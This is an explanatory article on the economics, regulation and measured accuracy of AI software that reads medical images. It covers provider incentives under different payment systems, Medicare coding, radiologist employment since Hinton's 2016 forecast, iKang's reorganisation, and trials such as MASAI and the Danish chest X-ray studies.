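Suppose first that an independent body sets the number of reads at the level best for patients, so providers can influence only the choice of cases. While providers gain from AI, they push it into cases where patients would do better without it, and once they lose from it, they hold it back. Each further case benefits patients less than the one before, and the payer stops extending AI when that benefit has fallen to −*s*/*λ*, where *λ* is the 0.75 just described. At *q* = 2 and a $20 fee, the payer leaves out cases where using AI would be worth up to about $4.70 each to patients. Better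 software increases this forgone benefit at the margin, which rises to $6.67 as the software approaches perfection. Better software can also reduce the use of AI. With the paper's numbers, as *q* goes from 0.24 to 2.74, the share of cases using AI falls from about 48% to 39%, while the share that would be best for patients rises from 46% to 54%.

If the same payer also decides how many reads to require, it can gain providers' support by requiring reads that patients wouldn't buy. The number of extra reads per case is *θ*/(*λc*), where *c* measures how quickly patients lose out as the number of reads moves away from their optimum. With *c* = 4, this is 0.5/(0.75 × 4), or one extra read for every six cases. The extra income keeps providers supportive for longer, and coverage doesn't fall below the patients' optimum until *q* reaches about 1.01.

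Paying for extra reads can be a cheap way to buy providers' support. At a $20 fee, the extra reads bring providers $1.67 per case but cost patients a net $1.11, because the first few unneeded reads are nearly worth their price. Paying providers the $1.67 directly would cost patients the full amount, and voters would be more likely to notice. Overall, patients in this example still lose less when an independent body sets the number of reads.

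How many reads are too many also depends on whether the providers' margin counts as a benefit to society. Fooken and colleagues treat the whole $20 fee as a cost, since patients pay it through premiums and taxes. But only $10 of it covers the radiologist's time, and the rest is margin that passes from patients to providers. Counting that margin as a benefit raises the best number of reads and reduces the excess from one in six cases to one in 24.

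### When a read earns nothing

Under fixed payment, the same equations give the opposite result. An extra read brings in no fee but still takes $10 of a radiologist's time, so the margin *θ* is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Losing reads to software now saves the provider money, and the gain becomes

*s*(*q*) = 0.25Φ(*q*) + 0.5Φ(*q* − 1)

Under fixed payment, providers' gain from using the software is never negative, so they have no financial reason to reject it, however capable it becomes. At *q* = 2, they gain about $13.30 a case, while providers on fee-for-service lose about $3.50. Providers on fixed payment also have a reason to use AI in cases where patients would be better off with conventional care.

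They will press for fewer human reads as well. In the paper's supplement, the number of reads the payer requires is

*h* = max{0, *h*ᴾ + *θ*/(*λc*)}

where *h*ᴾ is the number best for patients. Since *θ* is negative, the requirement falls short of *h*ᴾ. Fooken and colleagues work out no numbers for this case, but those from their main example give a shortfall of one read for every six cases. If patients would be best off with a radiologist checking half the scans, the rule would require a check on only a third. If they would be best off with a check on one scan in ten, the rule would require none at all.

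That second possibility matters for rule-out. Once software is good enough that a human check helps only a minority of patients, a provider on fixed payment has an incentive to drop the check for everyone, including the patients it would help. Health economists call this skimping, and worried about it in hospitals paid per case long before anyone proposed automated readers.

This is close to the hospital's decision rule, except that the provider also tries to change the regulations, as Katz did in New York. Paying radiologists per read would give them a reason to resist such a campaign, but also to demand unnecessary reads.

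With no margin, *θ* is zero, so providers gain whatever assistance saves them and have no reason to favour more or fewer reads. Salaried doctors come closest to this case. Researchers in Danish public hospitals, where pay depends on hours rather than output, evaluated autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays as a way to reduce radiologists' workload. Fooken and colleagues point out that radiologists there do not directly lose a fee when a read is replaced. The evaluation used old scans, so although it shows interest in the idea, it does not show that salaried doctors accepted it.

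### Who owns the software?

In the main model, providers keep the $5 saving even after software replaces their report, as a practice that runs its own software might. Radiologists who work for a hospital, or whose hospital bills for the software separately, may keep none of it. In this case, which the supplement also covers, radiologists lose both the $10 margin and the $5 they had been saving on assisted reads, so their gain when software replaces a report is 0.25Φ(*q*) − 0.75Φ(*q* − 1).

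Opposition then starts at a *q* of about 0.07 instead of 0.69, when the software can replace only 18% of reports instead of 38%. An unneeded paid report is also worth more to these radiologists, and the formula gives one unneeded report for every four cases instead of every six. Under these conditions, patients can be better off if the payer controls both decisions and wins the radiologists' support by paying for extra reads, but only when *q* is between about 2.85 and 4.12. In that range, the software can already replace around 97% of reports or more.

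In the US, radiologists' share of practice ownership fell from 63% to 46% between 2012 and 2024, while private equity's share rose from 1% to 13%, according to an opinion article by Ruthven and Agten that AuntMinnieEurope covered. They expect employers, vendors and private-equity firms to take most of the gains from AI, because salaries are a practice's largest expense and non-radiologists increasingly decide on staffing. They borrow a curve from the economist James Bessen, in which automation first lowers prices and creates jobs, then replaces the workers.

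Ruthven works in sales and marketing at Agten's radiology company, and the article is a forecast rather than a measurement. The current shortage of radiologists weakens its argument, because they can demand part of the gain as higher pay while they are hard to hire. Their average earnings are already rising. The ownership figures are still useful. At a company like Radiology Partners, which owns the drafting software Cognita, the owners can profit when software replaces a read, while an employee paid by volume loses income. Radiologists' professional bodies and the companies that employ their members may therefore lobby on opposite sides.

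### How far to trust the model

Fooken and colleagues predict that providers who earn a fee per read will oppose autonomous software more than salaried providers will. They also predict that the number of required reads will exceed what is best for patients by a larger margin where providers have more influence. They analysed no data, but comparing countries or hospitals with different payment rules could test both predictions.

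Some research supports the premise that professionals can influence fees and regulations. The paper cites findings that specialties closer to the committee advising Medicare on fees obtain higher prices, and that doctors' political spending affects state laws on what other professions may do. It also cites a study that found no evidence of more deaths or complications after a rule requiring doctors to supervise nurse anaesthetists was removed. So a supervision rule can remain in force after it stops being useful, although an automated reader could fail in very different ways from a nurse anaesthetist.

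The model's most questionable assumption is that everyone knows how good the software is and how many human reads patients need. In practice, people disagree about that number. When radiology's professional bodies told the FDA in 2020 that they supported assistive software but opposed autonomous reading, they may have been protecting income or may have honestly doubted the software's accuracy. We can't tell from the model which explanation is right, and Fooken and colleagues say they don't attribute motives to particular decisions.

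Several simpler assumptions also affect the results:

- Software learns to assist well before it can work alone. If both abilities arrived together, providers in the main example would oppose it from the start.
- Fees stay the same as software improves, whereas Medicare has begun cutting them. A smaller margin on each read would delay opposition.
- All cases bring providers the same gain. If AI spreads quickly into harder cases, where it still needs human help, the gap between actual and ideal use can narrow instead of widening.
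- Only one group lobbies. For an American inpatient, the hospital receives a fixed sum while the radiologist bills per read, and insurers and software companies have interests of their own.

### What happened when Medicare paid for software

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. The radiologist still interprets the whole image and bills for doing so. Fooken and colleagues cite two large studies, published in 2007 and 2015, that found no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

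This fits the early part of their curve, where providers support a tool that doesn't reduce their own fee and the payer buys more of it than patients need. It also shows that keeping a human reader doesn't guarantee good value, because Medicare paid for both the radiologist and the software, and patients got no more accurate results. But the history doesn't prove that radiologists pushed for the payment because it was profitable, since they may have expected the software to work.

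Medicare pays for autonomous eye examinations for people with diabetes even though no doctor reviews the image. If these examinations mainly reach patients who would otherwise go unscreened, eye specialists lose little income to them, so *θx* is small in the model. Specialists may even gain work from the software's referrals.

A normal chest X-ray in an American hospital is a harder case than the retinal examination, because a radiologist is usually already paid to read it. Medicare generally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency-room X-ray, so the radiologist would lose the fee if Medicare paid for the software's report instead. Medicare is willing to pay for an unchecked machine result in the retinal examination, but we can't infer from that how radiologists would respond to a machine result that replaced their own reading.

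### What Medicare pays for now

American doctors bill with CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Category I codes are permanent and normally lead to payment, while Category III codes are temporary and mainly track how often doctors use a new service. The AMA says the 2027 edition adds 10 AI-related codes, for a total of 43 across medicine. TriMed's *American College of Radiology (ACR)* counted only two Category I codes for newer imaging AI as of January 2026, against hundreds of cleared products. A code for software that measures plaque in the coronary arteries was due to take effect that month, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New Category I CPT code issued for AI-enabled coronary plaque analysis software*.

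Hospitals can also receive extra money for new technology used during an inpatient stay. For the 2027 fiscal year, Medicare will add up to $137.53 per case for BriefCase-Triage, which flags urgent findings on CT scans of the body, according to the ACR. The software only flags scans, so the payment does not eliminate any human reads. Medicare is making these payments harder to get by requiring every product to show a substantial clinical improvement, starting with the 2028 applications.

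In July 2026 Medicare proposed a broader payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". It covers software that analyses patient data and produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The proposal for hospital outpatients lists 36 codes that Medicare would pay for separately. It would move 21 of them into temporary payment groups ("a structured holding pen", according to Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) at close to their 2026 rates.

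A hospital that must cover AI software from a fixed sum needs a saving elsewhere to justify the cost, and dropping a human read is an obvious one. Separate payment from Medicare for each use protects the human read, because the hospital can profit from the software while still paying a radiologist. But Medicare could then end up buying software that adds little, as it did with computer-aided detection.

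The current codes mostly pay for software that assists, as Fooken and colleagues would predict. But this is weak evidence that radiologists' influence shaped the codes, because the FDA has cleared no autonomous radiology product that Medicare could pay for. Medicare may soon face a choice about whether to pay for autonomous software. In November 2026 it published a roadmap for clinical AI, and Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Billing for AI*, describe the administration's plans as its most concrete steps yet towards covering AI as a form of care in its own right. They note that paying for more automation would not settle who receives the money.

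## Has machine reading replaced radiologists so far?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that software would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar forecast a year later, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025).

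The ten years ended in 2026, and the United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their number had grown by about 10%. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

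Pay has risen too, though much less after adjusting for inflation. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over those years, so the real increase was about 9%, or about 20% using the newer average of $571,000.

People who think Hinton was wrong usually cite the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group based in Minnesota. Its radiology staff grew by 55% after his forecast, to more than 400, according to The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Mayo also has an AI team of 40 people, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that its radiology department uses more than 250 AI models. So a hospital can use a lot of AI and still hire radiologists. But Mayo's radiology staff grew more than five times as fast as the national workforce, and the difference probably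 reflects Mayo's own circumstances more than AI.

Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI. American radiologists train for five or six years, so if the country had followed his advice and stopped training new ones in 2016, about five classes of roughly 1,000 doctors would now be missing, or 15% of today's workforce. The employment figures don't test his other claim, that software would read scans better than people, because hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if it did.

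### Why American hospitals kept hiring

One explanation is that most of the software looks for a single finding, which is a very small part of a radiologist's job. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of American imaging. Models can also perform up to 20 percentage points worse at a hospital whose scans their developers didn't use.

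As in Britain, some of these tools add work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection and triage software does this in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Andrew Moriarity, who runs a large practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, published by the City University of New York's journalism school, that AI forces him to make more decisions every day.

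Many radiologists also seldom use the software. About two-thirds of American radiology departments had some AI, according to a survey described by Medical Brief, but Issue Number One puts the share of radiologists who used it routinely in 2025 at around 30%. A department with one stroke tool counts as a user even if most of its radiologists never open it. These limits help explain why AI did not replace radiologists over the past decade, but they are a weaker guide to the next one because the newer drafting models process the whole image.

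Demand for scans has also risen. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Older people, whose numbers grow each year, have at least twice as many scans as everyone else. Eric Christensen, research director at the Neiman institute, a radiology policy group, told Issue Number One that a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to order a scan than to do a full physical examination.

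Mousa argues that faster reading creates demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back in time to be useful, and cites the change from film to digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more on CT within a year of the change, and nobody was laid off. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

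This precedent is suggestive, but scanners also became faster in those years, so digital reading alone can't explain the change. Faster reading also can't raise the number of scans if nobody is free to take them. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach and carry out procedures. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halves reading time, a radiologist with that schedule saves 18% of their working time, compared with 50% for one who only reads scans.

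The 36% figure probably understates how much radiologists read today. It comes from staff radiologists in hospitals, but many radiologists now read remotely and rarely meet a patient. Interventional radiology, which uses images to guide procedures such as placing a catheter, has also become a specialist's job. Half of American radiologists did none of it in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Other duties may therefore protect radiologists' jobs at a teaching hospital like Mayo, but offer little protection at a company that only reads scans.

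The last explanation is regulation and insurance. Mousa writes that a maker would have to prove a lot before the FDA cleared an autonomous radiology product, including that the software rejects any scan it isn't fit to read. LumineticsCore, the retina test, can be used only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye damage, and it must stop and refer the patient if the photographs are poor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

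These rules require American hospitals to have every scan read, but a hospital could still employ half as many radiologists who each read twice as fast, so regulation can't be the main reason the number of radiologists rose. A company in China has cut its radiologist staff in this way.

### A company that cut its radiologists by 60%

iKang Healthcare sells health check-ups, mostly to employers who buy an annual examination for their staff. It runs more than 150 centres in 54 Chinese cities and interprets 7–8 million images a year, mainly X-rays and CT scans. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, a case study from the University of Hong Kong, describe how it reorganised its reading.

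Under the old system, each centre had two or sometimes three radiologists, who divided the day's scans. Each worked alone, going through a scan frame by frame and writing down anything abnormal. A senior general physician then combined the images with the patient's other results in a final report. iKang employed about 400 radiologists this way. Those in small cities saw fewer difficult cases than colleagues in Beijing or Shanghai, and their accuracy varied.

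iKang began testing AI in a few places in 2021 and extended it to every centre in 2025. A centre now uploads each scan to a central system, where software marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then checks the marks, looks over the rest of the scan and makes the final judgment. Most of these radiologists work in 16 regional reading centres, although some branches keep one on site to satisfy local rules. A scan from Yinchuan, a smaller city in the north-west, can go to the specialists in Xi'an.

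iKang then chose which radiologists to keep by estimating the workload in each region and assessing them on ability, error rate, reliability, attitude and seniority. About 160 remained, most of them experienced. The company raised their basic pay and added bonuses for extra reading. It also checks a sample of reads, penalises errors and rewards sustained accuracy. It had previously been reluctant to pay for accuracy because a bonus for each suspicious finding would have encouraged radiologists to report too many.

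The average radiologist's load rose from 20,000 images a year to 50,000, so 8 million images a year now require 160 radiologists instead of 400. Over 250 working days, that is 200 images a day, up from 80, or about two and a half minutes per image in an eight-hour day. iKang estimates that AI cut reading time by about half, which would reduce the need from 400 radiologists to 200. The other 40 jobs must have gone for other reasons, such as bonuses for extra reading or less idle time. A branch with enough work for one and a quarter radiologists has to employ two, while a regional centre can share the work more evenly.

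Some of the saving might therefore have been possible without AI. Gong and colleagues say that the time saved by the software allowed iKang to centralise, but teleradiology companies were pooling scans from many hospitals long before they had such software. Nobody has reported what iKang would have saved from regional centres alone.

There is less evidence on quality. The case study reports that missed diagnoses and misreads became less common but gives no rates. iKang reports that complaints fell by about half, from a small base. Even if accuracy did improve, the software may not be the reason, because iKang kept its better radiologists and changed their pay at the same time. The estimate of reading time is also iKang's own, and the case study cites no outside audit of the staff numbers, which describe the company's own operations.

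People who have scans at a work check-up also differ from hospital patients. They are mostly well enough to work, and most have no symptoms. Many of their scans are normal, and the results can usually wait a day. The radiologist mainly has to decide whether anything needs a specialist's attention. A hospital patient may have had surgery, may have three diseases at once, and may need to know within minutes whether one of them is getting worse. The hospital radiologist has to compare old scans and talk to the treating doctor, and software that marks suspicious areas saves little of that time.

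Two other differences made the cut easier. iKang's volume of images stayed level, so the time saved left it with surplus staff instead of being used to read more images. Its customers also buy a whole check-up, so the company presumably earns no separate fee for a read and keeps what it saves on reading. But when it flags a possible problem, it arranges and pays for the first specialist appointment, so false alarms cost it money as well as worrying the patient.

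American companies are also trying to build practices around AI. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. These practices still need radiologists for the final read. Where radiologists are in short supply, a practice paid per read can also use the time it saves to take on more scans instead of cutting staff.

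*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) contains three predictions about the job in 2035, each by someone who works in the field. Korchi, a radiologist, expects demand to grow faster than productivity and the profession to expand as a result. Beger, who works for the scanner maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists in better jobs. Agten, also a radiologist, expects a small, well-paid elite, a group that does procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI output for little more than a trainee's pay. So far, the United States resembles Korchi's prediction and iKang resembles Beger's. iKang raised the pay of the people who check its software's work, which doesn't support Agten's prediction about pay.

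### Fewer radiologists, fewer reads, or no read at all

iKang is often described as a place where AI replaced radiologists, and it did eliminate 240 of their jobs. Yet every scan there still gets one human read, just as before. A fall in the number of radiologists, a fall in the number of human reads per scan, and the complete absence of a human read are different outcomes, and each can happen without the others.

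| Setting | Number of radiologists | Human reads per scan |
|---|---|---|
| American hospitals and practices | Up about 10% in ten years | Unchanged, normally one |
| iKang | Down 60% | Unchanged, at one |
| Breast-screening trials | Not tested | Down by about 45% |
| Tuberculosis screening by software alone | Often none available beforehand | None |

In breast screening, the software takes over some of the second reads that European programmes require. Beger and colleagues cite two trials in which this reduced reading work, by 44% in Sweden and 46% in Britain. A radiologist remained responsible for every result. The trials don't show whether health services would employ fewer radiologists or give them other work. Other work seems more likely at first in Britain, where departments are short-staffed.

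The patient's risk depends mainly on the last column. A radiologist who loses a job at iKang has been replaced in the ordinary sense, but a human still reads the patient's scan, though with a heavier workload. Patients lose that check when a programme removes the only human read, even if nobody loses a job.

### Where software reports alone

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained the first European certificate for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays in 2022, which opened 32 European markets to its product, ChestLink. ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that full reports on abnormal X-rays are hard to automate because even like-minded radiologists often disagree about subtle findings. Sectra, a Swedish supplier of hospital imaging software, completed its purchase of Oxipit in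 April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

A certificate lets a hospital use the software this way, but few hospitals seem to have done so. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, the hospital "has not yet transitioned to fully autonomous reporting". The company says that Dutch law and the European AI Act require a physician to validate the result first. This admission is more believable than most claims in marketing case studies, because a vendor would normally prefer to announce that a customer had made the switch.

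The potential saving at Leiden is also small. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and ChestLink could clear 15–20% of them (3,450 to 4,600). About half of these X-rays are normal, so radiologists would still have to read most of the normal ones. Each X-ray takes three or four minutes to read, so full autonomy would save between 170 and 310 hours a year, less than a fifth of one full-time job, which is little reason to take on a legal dispute. Leiden is studying whether to accept slightly lower sensitivity so that the software clears more scans.

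Oxipit's ChestLink may suit check-ups better than hospitals. At a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, it could report 26% of all chest X-rays and 40% of those from healthy patients, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*, which repeats the company's announcement. These figures describe what the software could handle, not how many reports it has issued. Oxipit is best known for autonomous software, but another customer, the German Medical Institute in Cyprus, bought an assistive product. It detects findings, prioritises scans and prefills reports, and the institute chose it after comparing three vendors on more than 700 cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*.

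Vara, which received its certificate for normal mammograms in September 2026, could reach a large scale much sooner. Vara (2026) says more than half of Germany's organised breast-screening programme already uses its software, and it counts over 250,000 screenings a month. Radiologists were reading the mammograms when Vara built up that business, so the number is a guide to how many women autonomous reading could soon affect rather than to its use so far. The company would set the software's threshold separately at each site and watch for changes in equipment and daily performance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

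Beger and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet deployed autonomous reporting on the scale Agten imagines. That fairly describes hospital radiology in rich countries, but in tuberculosis screening, software reads chest X-rays without a human reader and has official approval to do so.

Tuberculosis is an infection that usually attacks the lungs, and it often shows on a chest X-ray before a person feels ill enough to see a doctor. Many of the countries with the most cases have very few radiologists. In its 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization conditionally recommended that software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Screening programmes in Africa and Asia now take the software and portable X-ray machines to villages, prisons and workplaces, though some keep a human reader too.

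The software gives each X-ray a score for how likely it is to show tuberculosis. The programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. That test, not the X-ray, normally confirms the disease, so a false alarm usually leads to one more test. A programme that can't afford many tests can raise its threshold, but it will miss more cases. A person who scores below the threshold gets no second check and may go home with undiagnosed tuberculosis.

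In the earlier decision rule, the extra misses per scan, *d*, depend on what the software replaces. The software may miss more cases than a skilled radiologist would. But it can find many more cases, making *d* negative, where X-rays would otherwise go unread for weeks or a village would not be screened at all. A hospital that already pays a radiologist to read its chest X-rays can't claim the same benefit. The recommendation also covers only tuberculosis, so it gives no assurance that the software would detect a lung tumour in the same image.

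## How accurate is machine reading when no radiologist checks it?

Measuring *d*, the extra misses per scan when no human looks, requires comparing software working alone with the human readers it replaces. The strongest trial of AI in radiology didn't make this comparison, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial is still the best evidence that software can safely take over some human reads, so it matters which reads the software took over.

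### A Swedish trial with 105,934 women

The MASAI trial ran in Sweden's national breast-screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, the program Transpara (version 1.7.0) first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

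*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the radiologists could see the score while they read. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to finish their own reading before switching on the marks. Under the protocol, they were to call back women whose mammograms were in the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which received the standard human reading.

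| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies from other programmes, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

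The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 12% fewer interval cancers with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the software would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

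The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. The software group therefore had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, although screening found 76 more cancers in that group. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so without the software, most of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have surfaced at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early can save a life, but treating a harmless one only harms the patient. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

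MASAI tested whether one radiologist with software can replace two radiologists for 90% of women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, even those with the lowest possible score, so MASAI did not test Katz's proposal, in which nobody would look at the mammograms that software classifies as normal.

### Replacing the second reader in Britain

The British study that Beger and colleagues cite alongside MASAI went further by counting the software's decision as one reader's. Beger and colleagues call it a trial, but it used old mammograms and changed no woman's care. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, began with 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602 of them. They kept the first human reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google program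 (version 1.2). Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of human readers, drawn from a group of 22, looked at the mammogram again and decided whether the woman should be recalled.

The arrangement with software had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the original arrangement with human readers. The sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and also counted cancers found between screenings or at the next round. Human readings fell by 46% rather than half, because the software couldn't process some mammograms, such as those of women with implants, which would still need two people. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total time saved is about 40%.

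Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9% of these cancers led to a recall after arbitration. The pairs of human readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), Xi and Golden, who work at Google, call for research on building experts' trust and making the software's results easier to explain. But more trust would not always have been justified, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that Warren and colleagues could check.

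The same pairs of human readers raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. In this study, the machine alone would have found more cancers but recalled almost 3,900 more healthy women.

Human readers often had earlier mammograms for comparison, and said these changed their decision in 60% of the arbitrated cases where they were available. An old mammogram can show that a suspicious-looking spot has been there unchanged for years. Software may not gain as much from earlier mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which giving a program the earlier scans made no significant difference to its accuracy.

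### Mammography software on its own

The best direct comparison between software and a person comes from the same British project. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the Google program on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services. It detected 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, so it would have recalled slightly more women. It was also more sensitive than the human readers' joint final decision.

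This supports Lubarsky's claim that software can beat people at finding breast cancer, though many of the researchers work for Google. The software marked the exact spot in 58% of the interval cancers it caught. The others should count only partly as successes, because a doctor following up the recall might have looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

The Norwegian researchers also estimated that sending only high-risk examinations to radiologists would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under double reading, two radiologists read each examination, so a cut of more than half would leave some examinations with no human reader.

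The number of cancers missed when scans go unread also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of what appears to be the software used in MASAI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If nobody had read the mammograms below the top score, the screening programme would have missed about 13% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which were diagnosed after human readers had cleared the mammograms, so the software could help radiologists find cancers they now miss.

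### Chest X-rays that software calls normal

Hospitals have come closest to using software alone on chest X-rays. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. The software wrongly cleared 10 of these, for a sensitivity of 99.1%, and only one of the 10 showed a critical finding. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%.

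A hospital using this program for rule-out would have issued 130 normal reports, and 10 of them, or one in 13, would have been wrong, even though the software catches 99% of abnormal X-rays. The hospital would also have lost money at the prices assumed earlier. Clearing 130 of 1,529 X-rays saves about $1.70 in radiologists' fees for each X-ray the software reads, and the software costs $2 per X-ray.

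A second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), tested a commercial program at several thresholds on 1,961 X-rays. The table gives the published results for normal X-rays, and the last two columns are calculated from the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared, out of 730 | Abnormal X-rays cleared, out of 1,231 | Share of "normal" reports that are wrong |
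|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | About 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | About 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | About 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% adds 165 correct normal reports and 11 wrong ones. Lowering it again to 98% adds another 41 correct reports and 13 wrong ones, so about a quarter of these extra reports would be wrong. Leiden, which is considering a lower sensitivity so that its software clears more scans, would need to know the point at which the added errors outweigh the benefits for its own patients.

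A difference of one percentage point in sensitivity can determine whether a radiologist sees an abnormal X-ray. In one case, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. At 98% sensitivity the software would have classified her X-ray as normal, while at 99% it would have passed it to a radiologist.

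The software's mistakes also tended to be worse. When the researchers set it to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' own reports (87.2%), the software and the radiologists each missed 158 abnormal X-rays, but 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner says this is probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the software doesn't. To miss no more critical findings than the radiologists, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%. A rule requiring software only to match radiologists' sensitivity would therefore have been too lax in these hospitals.

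### What counts as a normal X-ray?

The two Danish studies defined a normal X-ray differently. The first counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed no abnormality, and 28% met that definition. The second also accepted X-rays whose only findings were on a list of harmless ones that the researchers had drawn up beforehand, and 37% met that broader definition.

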